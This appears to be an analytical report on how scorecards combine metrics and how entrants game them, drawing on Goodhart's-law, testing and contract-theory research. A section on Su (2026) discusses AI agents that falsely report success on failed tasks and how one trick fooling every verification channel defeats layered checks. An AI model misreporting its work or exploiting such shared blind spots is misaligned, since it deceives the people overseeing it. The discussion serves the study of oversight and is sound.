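Small errors in the evaluator's weights do little harm because the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. If the weights are typically off by 20%, in random directions, the goal falls by about 2% on average. Giving a metric almost no weight does much more harm.

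The loss is this gradual only because the scorecard uses a soft conjunction. If the evaluator used a weighted sum, the entrant would spend its whole budget on the metric with the largest weight, and the true goal would fall to zero. If the evaluator used the minimum metric as the score, the entrant would split its budget evenly whatever the true weights were. An even split across n metrics always achieves at least 1/n of the best possible result, so with three metrics the goal cannot fall by more than two thirds.

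When the true weights are unknown, an evaluator can get the even split that provides this guarantee without using the minimum. G is linear in the true weights, so the evaluator maximises the expected value of G by using the average of the weights it considers possible. If it has no idea which metric matters most, these averages are equal, and a geometric mean with equal weights leads the entrant to divide its budget evenly, as the minimum does.

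### Planning for the average or for the worst

An evaluator that doesn't know the harms must also choose between averaging over possibilities and guarding against the worst one. Suppose it gives case B a probability of p and case A the rest. For an entrant with a prize above 80, the expected harm is 30 + 270p under the additive rule and 150 under the conjunctive rule, so the additive rule has the lower expected harm if p is below 4/9. An evaluator that guards against the worst case chooses the conjunctive rule regardless of p, because the worst-case harm is 300 under the additive rule and 150 under the conjunctive rule. It would do so even if p were 1%, when the expected harm under the additive rule is only about 33.

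The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues against this kind of caution in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He imagines an AI system that knows every variable that might matter but not which ones do. Some variables may be valuable, so that more is better. Others, such as the existence of conscious minds, may be necessary, so that if any of them falls below zero, everything valuable counts for nothing. Still others, such as suffering, may be disastrous if they go negative. Each possible set of variables that matter gives one candidate goal. The system can maximise the average of these candidates, which Armstrong calls U, or their minimum, which he calls μ.

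U and μ treat the potentially disastrous variables similarly, because both impose an exponentially growing penalty. They differ most on the necessary variables. If n of N candidates are truly necessary and one candidate fails, U loses only a fraction n/N of the value at stake, while μ treats all of it as lost. If only one of a trillion trillion candidates matters, μ still behaves as if all of them did. And if one candidate is already below zero, a system that maximises μ will give up almost everything valuable for a tiny chance of raising that candidate again.

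Armstrong's main argument, which is more general, is that anyone who prefers the minimum should have a reason to expect it to work better, such as a danger that the average overlooks. Once they can describe the danger, they can estimate how bad it is and how much they would give up to avoid it, and include that in the average. In the example above, an evaluator may fear that 300 units of harm would destroy public trust and so be as bad as 3,000. If the average counts the harm as 3,000, the evaluator prefers the additive rule only when p is below about 4%, which is far more cautious but still takes account of the probabilities.

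Armstrong says he has not fully proved this. He also allows that people may be too clever when they try to write all their real preferences into an average, in which case the minimum could be safer in practice. The average can also fail badly if its designer puts a variable in the wrong group. If a necessary variable is missing from the list of possibly necessary ones, the system may sacrifice it and lose everything.

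The best argument for the minimum comes from a reader's comment on the essay. A driver has to cross ground where an opponent has laid a known number of landmines. If the driver can estimate where the mines probably are, averaging works. If the driver knows only that the opponent wants to hit the vehicle, the sensible approach is to find the worst arrangement of mines and choose a route, perhaps at random, that does as well as possible against it. This approach looks much more like μ than U.

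This reply applies to scorecards when an entrant profits from the damage itself, as a saboteur would. Most entrants only want to pass, so they fake whichever points are easiest to fake, regardless of the harm, and an evaluator can form reasonable expectations about that. An evaluator that knows nothing about the harms doesn't need to assume an enemy either. Suppose it knows that the harms per point are 1, 4 and 10, but considers every order equally likely. For the entrant in the worked example, the additive rule then leads to an expected 150 units of harm whenever the prize is above 30. The conjunctive rule leads to none until the prize reaches 80, and exactly 150 after that. Averaging over the orders therefore favours the conjunctive rule for this entrant, without assuming the worst case.

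Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objects in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that if each candidate goal is slightly wrong, their average is also slightly wrong, and optimising it strongly may turn out just as badly. Averaging gives good guarantees only if the true goal is among the candidates. Even then, the system has only a weak incentive to hedge. A true goal with a weight of 40% can lose everything if the wrong candidates, which together have 60%, gain as much. Only a weight above one half guarantees it any protection. According to *AISC team report*, averaging requires the decision-maker to have correct beliefs about how good its approximation is.

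Armstrong replied in the comments that the danger of losing everything arises only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources. If losing a key variable makes the goal's value collapse, and the candidate goals reflect this, then an evaluator who uses their average won't easily allow the collapse. He expected the best approximation to look like a smooth minimum of all the features with different weights, which is a soft conjunction. So averaging over candidate goals can lead an evaluator away from a plain sum of the metrics.

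*The reverse Goodhart problem* presents the minimum more favorably. If the true goal is an average and the proxy is the result of the worst-off, the goal can never turn out worse than the proxy, because an average is never below its lowest component. Commenters objected that this works only because the proxy's designer already knew the goal, whereas people usually need proxies because they cannot measure the goal. For a scorecard, the guarantee also requires honest metrics. An entrant that has faked a 60 on every metric has a minimum of 60, but its true average is still 50.

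### Goals that no metric covers

These calculations all assume that the evaluator has a metric for everything that matters. Armstrong accepts that neither U nor μ helps if a key variable is missing, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the problem. If an AI system's target mentions only world GDP and human survival, no function of those two variables will make it take happiness into account. The same limit applies to sums, minimums and any other rule for combining metrics, because each is a function of those metrics.

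Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove this formally in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can describe only J of them to an AI system, which maximises a score based on those J. Resources are limited, so the system eventually has to take from one attribute to add to another. Their first result is that if the system settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the system could raise the score by taking a little more from it and adding to a measured attribute, so it would not have settled. A car maker has a similar reason to strengthen the seats that a crash test covers and neglect the others.

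This need not be a disaster if the lowest value is tolerable, but their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Roughly, the theorem requires that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one unmeasured attribute can fall far enough. The person's welfare then ends up below any given level. The first condition is likely to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less to the person, or uses up more resources, than the last.

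Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its owner cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true goal is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best total is therefore 20, with 5 of each. If the score includes only revenue and engagement quality, the system raises both to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14. In their simulation, the true goal rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the owner measures.

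The theorems cover every score that strictly increases with each measured attribute, including a weighted sum. They don't cover the minimum, because raising a metric that isn't the lowest leaves it unchanged. But the first theorem extends to the minimum if its proof is changed slightly, so that the system takes a little from an unmeasured attribute and adds some to all the measured ones at once. In the recommendation example, scoring by the lower of the two measured attributes leads to the same state as scoring by their sum.

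A pass mark does better because the system gains nothing by scoring above it. If the owner requires only 6 on each measured attribute, meeting the requirement takes 72 of the 100 units, and the remaining 28 would allow about 3.7 on each of the other two, though the scorecard doesn't make the system use them that way. Requiring an average of 6 would leave just as much room, so the protection here comes from the limit on what the evaluator rewards and not from the rule for combining metrics.

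The conjunctive rule can do more damage to unmeasured goals because gaming can take more resources under it. Suppose that everything the entrant in the worked example uses for gaming comes out of work that no metric covers. An entrant with a prize above 80 then takes 80 units from that work under the conjunctive rule and 30 under the additive rule. Entrants with prizes between 30 and 80 game only under the additive rule, so the conjunctive rule does less of this damage in total only if fewer than three eighths of the entrants with a prize above 30 also have one above 80.

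These theorems show the eventual effect of unlimited optimisation but don't show much about how soon the harm begins. The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), was positive about the paper overall but questioned whether its results apply to current real-world settings and found the conditions hard to interpret.

An evaluator can partly compensate for missing metrics by adjusting the weights. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* considers people who must spend effort or money to change their features, only some of which the evaluator sees. The best linear score is a projection of the true quality score, roughly the closest match that the visible features can produce.

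Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies. One is to make the system hold every unmeasured attribute constant, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. This is difficult because the list of unmeasured attributes is long and partly unknown. The other is to keep changing which attributes the score includes. At each step, the person measures the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, which in the recommendation example are the ones the system has neglected most. The person then changes the selection before the unmeasured ones fall too far.

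Regular updates guarantee improvement only if the system is efficient, meaning it reduces unmeasured attributes only in order to increase measured ones. Without that assumption, the system might destroy much diversity for a negligible gain in revenue. A person who plans for the worst would then do best to switch the system off immediately, which yields zero benefit. Updating also works only if the system changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to respond, and if it cannot stop them from changing the score.

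## Measurement error, honest failures and extreme scores

The calculations so far give each entrant a fixed honest result on every metric. Real results also depend on luck, such as which questions come up or who marks the answers. An entrant that truly meets the standard may fail because of bad luck (a false failure), and one that doesn't may pass because of good luck (a false pass).

### Ten chances to fail

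Suppose an entrant has a 95% chance of passing each of ten metrics, and the errors on them are independent. Its chance of passing all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An entrant with a 95% chance of passing each of ten metrics fails the conjunctive rule about four times in ten if the results are independent. If the entrant always passed or failed all ten together, it would pass the rule 95% of the time. Real scorecards usually fall between these two cases.

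Under the additive rule, independent errors partly cancel. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, an entrant with a 95% chance of passing each metric has true results 8.2 points above the thresholds. The average of ten errors has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the entrant's average falls below the pass mark about once in ten million tries.

The conjunctive rule is much better at rejecting entrants that are slightly too weak on every metric. An entrant whose true results are 2 points below every threshold passes the additive rule 10% of the time and the conjunctive rule about once in 42,000 tries.

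An evaluator can reduce false failures by lowering the thresholds. To give the first entrant a 95% chance of passing all ten metrics, it has to lower each threshold by 4.6 points. But this also helps entrants that game, since a shortfall of 10 points on each metric shrinks to 5.4 points.

### What testing research found

Universities face this problem when they decide which students may continue. Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, compared pass rules for the first year of a Dutch degree, where grades run from 1 to 10. She based her simulation on the results of 821 psychology students in Rotterdam and varied the number of tests (8 or 12), their reliability, the correlation between them and the number of retakes. She simulated 500 groups of 2,000 students for each of the 144 combinations. The table gives some of her results, averaged over all combinations.

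| Requirement | All students misjudged | Qualified students who fail | Unqualified students who pass | Passing students who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 62% | 95% |
| 5.5 on every test | 24% | 31% | 21% | 68% |
| Average of 6.5 | 23% | 5% | 44% | 73% |
| 6.5 on every test | 10% | 42% | 7% | 44% |
| Average of 6.0, and 4.0 on every test | 18% | 12% | 41% | 89% |

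At the same required grade, the conjunctive rule fails many more qualified students than the additive rule and passes a smaller share of unqualified ones. At a required grade of 6.0, the additive rule fails 3% of qualified students and passes 55% of unqualified ones, while the conjunctive rule fails 37% and passes 14%. The last row shows the rule that Rotterdam used, an average with a low minimum for each test. Both of its error rates lie between those of the other two rules, but it misclassifies slightly more students in total, 18% compared with 14% for the additive rule and 17% for the conjunctive rule.

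The conjunctive rule with a cutoff of 6.5 misjudged only 10% of students, but her averages imply that roughly nine in ten students had a true score below 6.5 on at least one test, so failing everyone would have been about as accurate. Because so few students were qualified, more than half of those who passed were unqualified.

Yocarini also judged each rule by its own standard, counting a student as qualified if their true scores, without any luck, would have passed that rule. The simulation therefore measures how consistently each rule applies its own standard, but doesn't show which standard produces better psychologists. It also assumes that students behave the same under every rule, so it provides no evidence about gaming.

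Other studies mostly find that some compensation reduces errors. Yocarini reports that Douglas and Mislevy (2010) found more false failures and more false passes under a conjunctive rule than under an additive one, and that the difference was larger when there were more tests. At a required grade of 5.5, her own averages also imply more false passes under the conjunctive rule (about 15% of all students) than under the additive rule (about 4%). Her table seems to contradict this because it gives false passes as a share of unqualified students, and a conjunctive rule makes many more students unqualified.

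Lord (1962), whose result Yocarini also summarises, showed that a conjunctive rule is not the best choice for noisy scores even when the true standard is conjunctive. Suppose that a student who scores 5.5 on a test has a 50% chance of a true score of at least 5.5, while one who scores 5.4 has a 45% chance. If the two tests are independent, a student with 5.5 on both has a 25% chance of truly meeting both standards, while a student with 5.4 and 9 has a chance of about 45%. The conjunctive rule passes the first student and fails the second. A better rule would let a very high score offset a narrow miss, as a soft conjunction does.

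In *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, Douglas (2007) found that decisions were more reliable when the tests were more closely related. In *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, McBee, Peters and Waterman (2014) compared "and", "or" and "mean" rules for identifying gifted children and simulated the state of Georgia's system, which mixes several requirements. According to Yocarini, errors in their study increased when the tests were less reliable or less correlated, and false failures outnumbered false passes.

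Supporters of compensation often argue that an average is more reliable than a single grade. Yocarini cites Haladyna and Hess (1999) as saying that this argument holds only when the tests are highly correlated. She also found that the two rules differed less when correlations were high, and recommended allowing compensation only within groups of related courses. She reports that Chester (2003) concluded that the choice of measures matters as much as the rule for combining them.

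### Why honest entrants might game

False failures give entrants that deserve to pass a reason to game. Suppose the entrant with a 95% chance of passing each of ten metrics is competing for a prize of 100. Under the conjunctive rule, its expected winnings are 60 without gaming. If it fakes 4.6 points on every metric, its chance of passing all ten rises to 95%, which adds 35 to its expected winnings. This takes 46 faked points in total, so gaming is worthwhile if the average cost per point is below about 0.76. Under the additive rule, the entrant already passes almost every time, so it has no reason to game.

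An entrant whose true average is exactly at the additive pass mark has a 50% chance of passing. Adding 26 points to one metric raises its average by 2.6 points and its chance of passing to 95%. The higher chance is worth 45, so gaming is worthwhile if each point costs less than about 1.7. An additive rule therefore gives entrants near its pass mark an incentive to game, while a conjunctive rule with many noisy metrics also gives one to entrants comfortably above every threshold.

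Under the conjunctive rule, the value of faking one metric also depends on the others. If an entrant is sure to pass every metric except one, on which it has a 50% chance, faking that metric to guarantee a pass is worth half the prize. If it also has an independent 50% chance on a second metric, guaranteeing a pass on the first is worth only a quarter of the prize. Entrants therefore have the strongest incentive to game a metric when they are likely to pass the others.

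### What retakes change

Retakes can remove most false failures. If the entrant with a 95% chance on each metric can retake any metric it fails once, its chance on each rises to 99.75%, and its chance of passing all ten rises from 60% to 97.5%. If it has to retake the whole scorecard instead, its chance of passing is 84%. Retakes don't help if the error is the same on every attempt, as when a software test always rejects a correct answer.

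But retakes also give weak entrants more chances to get lucky. The entrant whose true results are 2 points below every threshold has a 42% chance of passing the additive rule at least once in five attempts. Under the conjunctive rule, its chance over five attempts is about 0.01% if it must pass all ten metrics at once, but 28% if it can keep each pass and try each metric up to five times. Letting entrants keep their passes therefore removes much of the conjunctive rule's protection against this entrant, even without any faking.

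Yocarini found that more retakes reduced false failures and increased false passes. False failures fell more under conjunctive rules, as she had expected, but false passes rose more under rules that allowed compensation. She assumed that students learned something before a retake, which raised their true scores by half a grade point. *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions* had reported mixed results from giving students several chances, and suggested that later studies include learning between attempts.

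An evaluator can limit lucky passes by averaging all attempts instead of keeping the best one. Averaging reduces measurement error without rewarding entrants for trying more often, provided each attempt uses new questions. If the questions stay the same, entrants can also game the retakes by learning the answers.

### Extreme scores

Near a threshold, ordinary bad luck is the main problem for a conjunctive rule. When an evaluator picks a handful of winners from thousands of entrants, or developers train an AI system to score as high as possible, rare and very large errors in an entrant's favour matter because they may produce the highest scores. How often these errors occur depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the chance of an error larger than t falls as t grows.

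In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a metric that equals the goal plus an independent error, and how its correlation with the goal among top scorers changes as selection becomes stricter. With normally distributed errors, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. With an exponential error and a goal that cannot exceed a fixed limit, the correlation reaches exactly zero at a certain point, beyond which stricter selection neither improves nor harms the goal.

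Power-law errors, where very large values are much more common, can be worse. If the error has a heavier tail than the goal, the metric and the goal can become negatively correlated among top scorers, so stricter selection leads to worse results on the goal. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a metric with an overall correlation of 0.9 with the goal should not be used to select fewer than the top 49% of candidates. The limit is 14% at a correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995.

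Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection still improves the goal, even as the correlation between score and goal disappears among top scorers. But they also built a heavy-tailed example in which large errors are most likely when the goal is low. In that example, selecting for ever higher scores drives the goal to its minimum. Gaming can create the same pattern, since the weakest entrants often have the most to gain from faking. The paper leaves open whether combining several metrics would help.

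For two metrics that measure the same goal, the effect of combining them is easy to calculate. The average of the metrics equals the goal plus the average error, while the lower metric equals the goal plus the lower error. Suppose the errors are independent and each exceeds t with probability 1/t². For large t,

P(average error > t) ≈ 2 × 1/(2t)² = 1/(2t²)

P(lower error > t) = 1/t² × 1/t² = 1/t⁴

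At t = 10, these probabilities are about 0.005 and exactly 0.0001. The first is approximate because it assumes that one error accounts for the whole sum. If neither error can be below 1, the true value is about 0.006. A single error above 20 can push the average above 10, but the minimum exceeds 10 only if both errors do.

The difference matters a great deal when good entrants are rare. Suppose 100,000 entrants have no real merit and 20 are good enough to exceed the mark of 10 under either rule. Averaging lets through about 500 of the worthless entrants, so only 4% of those above the mark are good. Taking the minimum lets through about 10 of them, so two thirds of those above the mark are good. An evaluator using the average would have to raise the mark to about 71 to keep out as many worthless entrants, which might exclude the good ones too.

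The minimum has this advantage only for errors in the entrant's favour. If large negative errors are as common as large positive ones, the probabilities are roughly as follows.

| | One metric | Average of two | Lower of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above +10 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Error below −10 | 1% | 0.5% | 2% |

Scoring by the minimum therefore makes extreme false passes much rarer but extreme false failures more common. This suits an evaluator that needs only a few winners and can miss some good entrants without much harm, but it is a poor choice for a licensing body that must treat every applicant fairly.

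Using the minimum instead of the average helps much less when errors are light-tailed. If both errors are normal, the chance that their average exceeds three standard deviations of a single error is about 1 in 90,000, while the chance that the lower error does is about 1 in 550,000. The ratio is about 6, compared with 50 in the heavy-tailed example.

The minimum has its largest advantage over the average when one metric has heavy-tailed error and the other has normal error. If one error follows the power law above and the other is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average still exceeds 10 with probability about 0.0025, because the heavy-tailed error can push it that high alone. The minimum practically never exceeds 10. One metric without heavy-tailed error is enough to protect the minimum from extreme luck, just as one metric that is hard to fake can protect it from gaming.

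### One trick that fools every check

Multiplying these small probabilities is valid only if the errors are independent. If the two heavy-tailed errors were always identical, the average and the minimum would each exceed 10 with probability 0.01, and the minimum would have no advantage. Even if a single trick adds more than 10 points to both metrics for only one entrant in a thousand, the chance that the minimum exceeds 10 rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011.

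Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a preprint dated November 2026, relies on independence for a bound on gaming. The paper concerns AI agents that work for one user over long periods and may report success on tasks they have failed. Each claim goes through K verification channels, such as a test of the finished work or a check of the agent's activity log. Channel k detects a false claim with probability sₖ, independently of the others. A false claim escapes only if every channel misses it, so this is a conjunctive rule. Su's theorem is

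gaming rate ≤ (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_K)

where the gaming rate is the fraction of claimed successes that are false. With three channels that each detect 80% of false claims, the bound is 0.2³ = 0.8%.

The proof does not establish this. It correctly shows that the product is the chance that a given false claim goes undetected. It then treats this chance as a limit on the fraction of claims that are false, but that fraction also depends on how many false claims the agent makes. Suppose an agent completes 100 of 1,000 tasks but claims success on all of them. The three channels miss about 7 of the 900 false claims. About 107 claims survive, and 6.7% of them are false, more than eight times the supposed limit. Before the checks, 90% of the claims are false. If the agent completed no tasks, every surviving claim would be false.

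Su assumes that the penalty for a detected lie at least cancels the gain from it, which isn't enough to close the gap. If the penalty only cancels the gain, the agent loses nothing when a lie is detected and still gains when it isn't, so it may as well lie every time. A penalty large enough that the agent loses by lying on average would deter it, but that is a stronger assumption than the theorem states.

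A weaker statement does hold. Let f be the fraction of submitted claims that are false and u the product in Su's bound. The fraction of all submitted claims that are both false and undetected is f × u, which cannot exceed u. The fraction of surviving claims that are false is

fu / (fu + 1 − f)

This can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on f.

Even the weaker statement fails if the channels share a weakness. Suppose 5% of false claims use a trick that fools every channel, and each channel independently detects 80% of the rest. Each channel on its own then misses 24% of false claims. An evaluator who assumes the channels are independent would multiply these miss rates together and expect far too few false claims to escape.

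| Number of channels | Expected to escape if independent | Actually escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 0.00006% | 5.0% |

Adding channels can never bring the rate below 5%, and that is only the share of lies that use the trick now. Once an agent discovers that the trick works, it can use it for every false claim, and all of them will escape detection however many channels there are. Ensembles of reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training, have the same problem when the models share the same mistakes.

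Su acknowledges that the independence assumption fails if the agent can influence which channel checks it, and recommends reporting where independence fails. Su also notes that channels have different weaknesses. An agent can lie in its own report, a program wrapped around a tool can falsify the tool's log, and a test of the finished work may be too narrow.

Su's experiments provide little support for the bound. In a simulation of 3,000 tasks, replacing the review's metrics with success alone raised the gaming rate only from 11.5% to 11.7%. The simulated agent faced a single overall chance of detection, so the simulation could not test what happens when independent channels multiply. In a separate experiment of 240 runs with two real language models, false claims made up at most 1.7% of claimed successes in any condition. Those tasks were short and had external checks, and Su says the results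 could not show how agents behave on longer work when they control their own reporting.

An evaluator can look for shared weaknesses by running the same false claims through all the channels and counting how many escape detection in every one. In the example with three channels, this would reveal the true escape rate of 5.8%, which separate tests of each channel would miss. But the test only covers tricks the evaluator has thought to try.

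## What contract theory and strategic classification prove

The cost model used so far only lets an entrant fake points under a rule it knows. Economists and computer scientists have also proved results for entrants who do real work, guess at hidden weights or take tests one after another. Contract theory studies how an employer should pay people whose effort it cannot observe. Strategic classification studies how to classify people who change their features to pass. The theorems allow entrants different actions, so a result about people who can only work may not hold for people who can only fake.

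### Paying for one task out of two

Employers pay fixed wages surprisingly often, given that people respond to incentives. The older explanation is risk, since measured output depends partly on luck and most employees dislike pay that depends on luck. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives another explanation, which works even when the measure is good and employees respond strongly to it. When an employee has several tasks, putting effort into one makes it harder to put effort into the others. If the employer raises the pay for one task, the employee takes effort away from the rest.

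In an invented example, an employee puts effort a into a task that the employer can measure and b into one that it cannot. The employee enjoys some work for its own sake, but each task makes the other more tiring. The net cost to the employee is

½a² + ½b² + ½ab − 6(a + b)

If the employer pays α for each unit of measured effort, the employee does best with a = 4 + 4α/3 and b = 4 − 2α/3.

| Pay per unit (α) | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
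|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The best incentive rate depends on how the two efforts combine in the employer's goal. If only the lower effort matters, the employer should pay a fixed wage. If the goal is the product of the two efforts, a weak incentive of about 0.9 per unit is best, once the employer also compensates the employee for the extra effort.

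If the employer could measure both tasks and paid 3 per unit for each, the employee would put 6 into both. The problem is therefore the missing metric, which no combining rule can make up for. The employee in this model never fakes work, but the incentive causes specialisation, which does harm because the goal needs both tasks.

### Hidden and random weights

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they could not tell which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when such secrecy helps an employer. They start from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, with two measured tasks, and add two types of employee, who differ in which task they find easier. Only the employee knows which type he or she is. The employee is risk-averse, and the employer wants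 balanced effort. They prove that an employer who announces a linear pay formula, or even a menu of formulas to choose from, cannot get both types to work on both tasks.

Their remedy is to write two formulas, each of which pays more for a different task, and to commit to choosing between them at random. The employee has to work before learning which one applies, so balancing effort across the tasks insures against either outcome. Making the weights in each formula more unequal leads the employee to balance effort more evenly.

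Hidden weights can turn an additive rule into a soft conjunction, and the entrant's attitude to risk determines how strong the conjunction is. Suppose a coin toss picks one of two metrics, and the entrant's pay equals its result on that metric. If the entrant values money m at m^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where ρ measures its dislike of risk, the gamble is worth the same to it as a certain payment equal to the power mean of the two metrics with p = 1 − ρ. That payment is the ordinary average if the entrant doesn't mind risk (ρ = 0) and the geometric mean if ρ = 1, when its value of money is logarithmic. For an extremely cautious entrant, the payment is close to the minimum of the two metrics.

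For example, an entrant has 12 hours, and each hour adds 11 points to the first metric or 10 to the second. With known equal weights, it spends all 12 hours on the first metric. With the coin toss and ρ = 1, it spends 6 hours on each and scores 66 and 60.

A risk-averse employee wants higher pay in return for the uncertainty of random weights. For every random scheme of this kind, Ederer and his co-authors find an announced one that induces the same total effort while exposing the employee to less risk. An announced scheme is better overall if the employee has no private knowledge or isn't risk-averse enough to put effort into both tasks, or if the employer has too little need for balanced effort.

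They also prove that random weights are better for the employer in three settings: when the employee only slightly prefers one task, when the employee strongly dislikes risk and luck has little effect on the measures, and when spreading effort would do little to reduce the effect of luck on pay. In these settings the employer can do almost as well as if it knew which task the employee finds easier.

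The random scheme does not pay by the lower of two results, since the coin may just as well favour the higher one. A related scheme, which Ederer and colleagues call ex post discretion, makes weaker assumptions about what the employer can commit to. Suppose the employer may choose between the formulas x₁ + kx₂ and kx₁ + x₂ after it sees the results, with k between 0 and 1. An employer that wants to pay as little as possible will always choose the formula that gives the lower result full weight, so the employee earns

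min(x₁, x₂) + k × max(x₁, x₂)

With k = 0, this is the minimum, and with larger k it is a mixture of the two rules. The employee only needs to know that the employer is stingy.

Ederer and his co-authors use "gaming" for any exploitation of a pay scheme, including choosing the easier task, which this report calls specialisation. Some of the cases that motivated them involved faking, such as law schools creating make-work jobs for their own graduates to improve their *U.S. News* ranking, but their model does not include it. When the weights are hidden, a risk-averse faker would also have a reason to spread its faking over several metrics, which would make faking harder but would not necessarily stop it.

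### Benchmarks drawn at random

An evaluator can also hide which metrics exist. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an evaluator that wants an AI developer to improve on every task society cares about but knows only some of those tasks, while the developer may know others. Whatever fixed set of tasks the evaluator publishes, the developer trains for those tasks, and in some cases society gets less than the best possible model.

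In the alternative, the evaluator draws one task at random from its private collection after the developer has chosen its model. The developer then maximises its average score over the tasks it thinks the evaluator might hold, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Society's loss compared with the best possible model is at most

4B × TV

where B is the largest difference in score that two models can have on one task. TV is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' true importance. It runs from 0, when the two match, to 1. The loss can never exceed B in any case, so the bound is informative only when TV is below one quarter.

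The benefit comes from the developer not knowing the evaluator's list, and in particular from its belief that the evaluator may test things the evaluator has never thought of. A developer that guessed the true list would train only for that list. Risk aversion plays no part here. For a developer that cares only about its expected score, a random draw from a known list is the same as an average over that list.

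Repeated tests give the list away. Suppose the evaluator draws k tasks in each round and the developer sees them afterwards. If there are N tasks in total and the developer begins with correct beliefs about what matters, Truong and colleagues bound the loss after t rounds by

4B × kt/(kt + N)

This bound exceeds B, and so guarantees nothing, once the number of tasks the developer has seen is more than a third of the total. With 400 tasks and eight draws a round, that happens in round 17. The leak may also be much faster than the formula suggests. The theorem's parameters for the developer's initial beliefs add up to 1, which gives those beliefs the weight of a single observation, so the first task the developer sees would count as much as all its initial beliefs. The formula fits only if the initial beliefs carry the weight of N observations.

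Drawing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores noisier, since their variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tasks drawn. The better remedy is for the evaluator to regularly find neglected tasks and add them to the collection. The loss can then rise at first and later fall, because what the developer learns about the evaluator comes closer to what society needs. This assumes that the evaluator is more likely to find larger gaps, for instance through users' complaints. In practice, adding tasks is slow. HELM, a public suite of language model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

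Truong and his co-authors simulated the game with 400 tasks and eight skills, based on the answers of 48 AI systems to MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. The evaluator knew 90 tasks, which covered only four of the skills. Under the random draw, a developer that knew all eight skills and could sample enough tasks came close to the best possible model. Publishing more of the 90 tasks did not achieve this. But developers in the game can only improve on tasks, not fake them, so the result is about coverage and doesn't show whether random draws deter cheating.

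### Passing tests together or in turn

The opposite assumption holds in *Sequential Strategic Screening*, where entrants can fake but never improve. Cohen and colleagues assume that entrants know every test, that only those who honestly pass them all are qualified, and that the cost of faking is the straight-line distance an entrant moves. The example in which taking two tests in turn costs less than taking them together has a simple geometry. An entrant starts with 0 on both features and faces these tests:

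Test 1: 4x₂ − 3x₁ ≥ 1

Test 2: x₁ ≥ 1

To pass both tests at once, it must move to the corner at (1, 1), a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If it takes them in turn, it can move up to (0, ¼), which just passes test 1, then sideways to (1, ¼), which passes test 2, for a total distance of 1.25. It would then fail test 1 badly, but nobody repeats that test. Their general formula gives 1.24 for the shortest route, which moves slightly to the right on the way up.

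The saving depends on the angle of the corner in which an entrant passes both tests, which is about 53 degrees here. If the corner is very narrow, an entrant may have to travel a long way to reach it but only a short way to reach each side. At 90 degrees or more, the saving disappears. Separate thresholds on two metrics meet at exactly 90 degrees, so there is no saving if entrants can game each metric separately.

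The proposed defence is to make every test stricter by the most that an entrant can fake. If the true threshold is 60 on each metric and entrants can fake at most 10 points in total, the evaluator sets each threshold at 70. An entrant whose honest result is below 60 on any metric then cannot pass. Among all sets of linear tests that admit no unqualified entrant, this one provably admits the largest number of qualified entrants.

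This protection hurts honest entrants. An entrant with 65 on two metrics is qualified but has to fake 5 points on each to pass, so it fails if it refuses to fake. An entrant with 61 on both would have to move 12.7 points, which exceeds the faking budget, so it fails even if it fakes. When tests conflict, more qualified entrants can clear the raised thresholds one at a time than all at once, as in Qiu and Shan's model. The evaluator also has to know the faking budget. If budgets differ and it plans for the largest, it will reject more qualified entrants with small budgets.

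### Retakes and the best of each section

Universities in the United States combine results from repeated admissions tests in two main ways. Under single-sitting, a student's score is the best total from one day. Under superscoring, the university combines the student's best mathematics result and best verbal result, even if they come from different days. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) compares the two rules. Students in its model can improve their results by studying, and can also take the test a second time to benefit from luck alone. Both studying and retaking are less of a burden for richer students.

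Both policies are additive across subjects and differ only in whether the university picks the best result before or after adding. Suppose luck on each section is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 30 points, and a student retakes the test without more study. The retake raises the expected total by about 24 points under single-sitting and about 34 under superscoring, because superscoring can combine a lucky mathematics result from one sitting with a lucky verbal result from the other.

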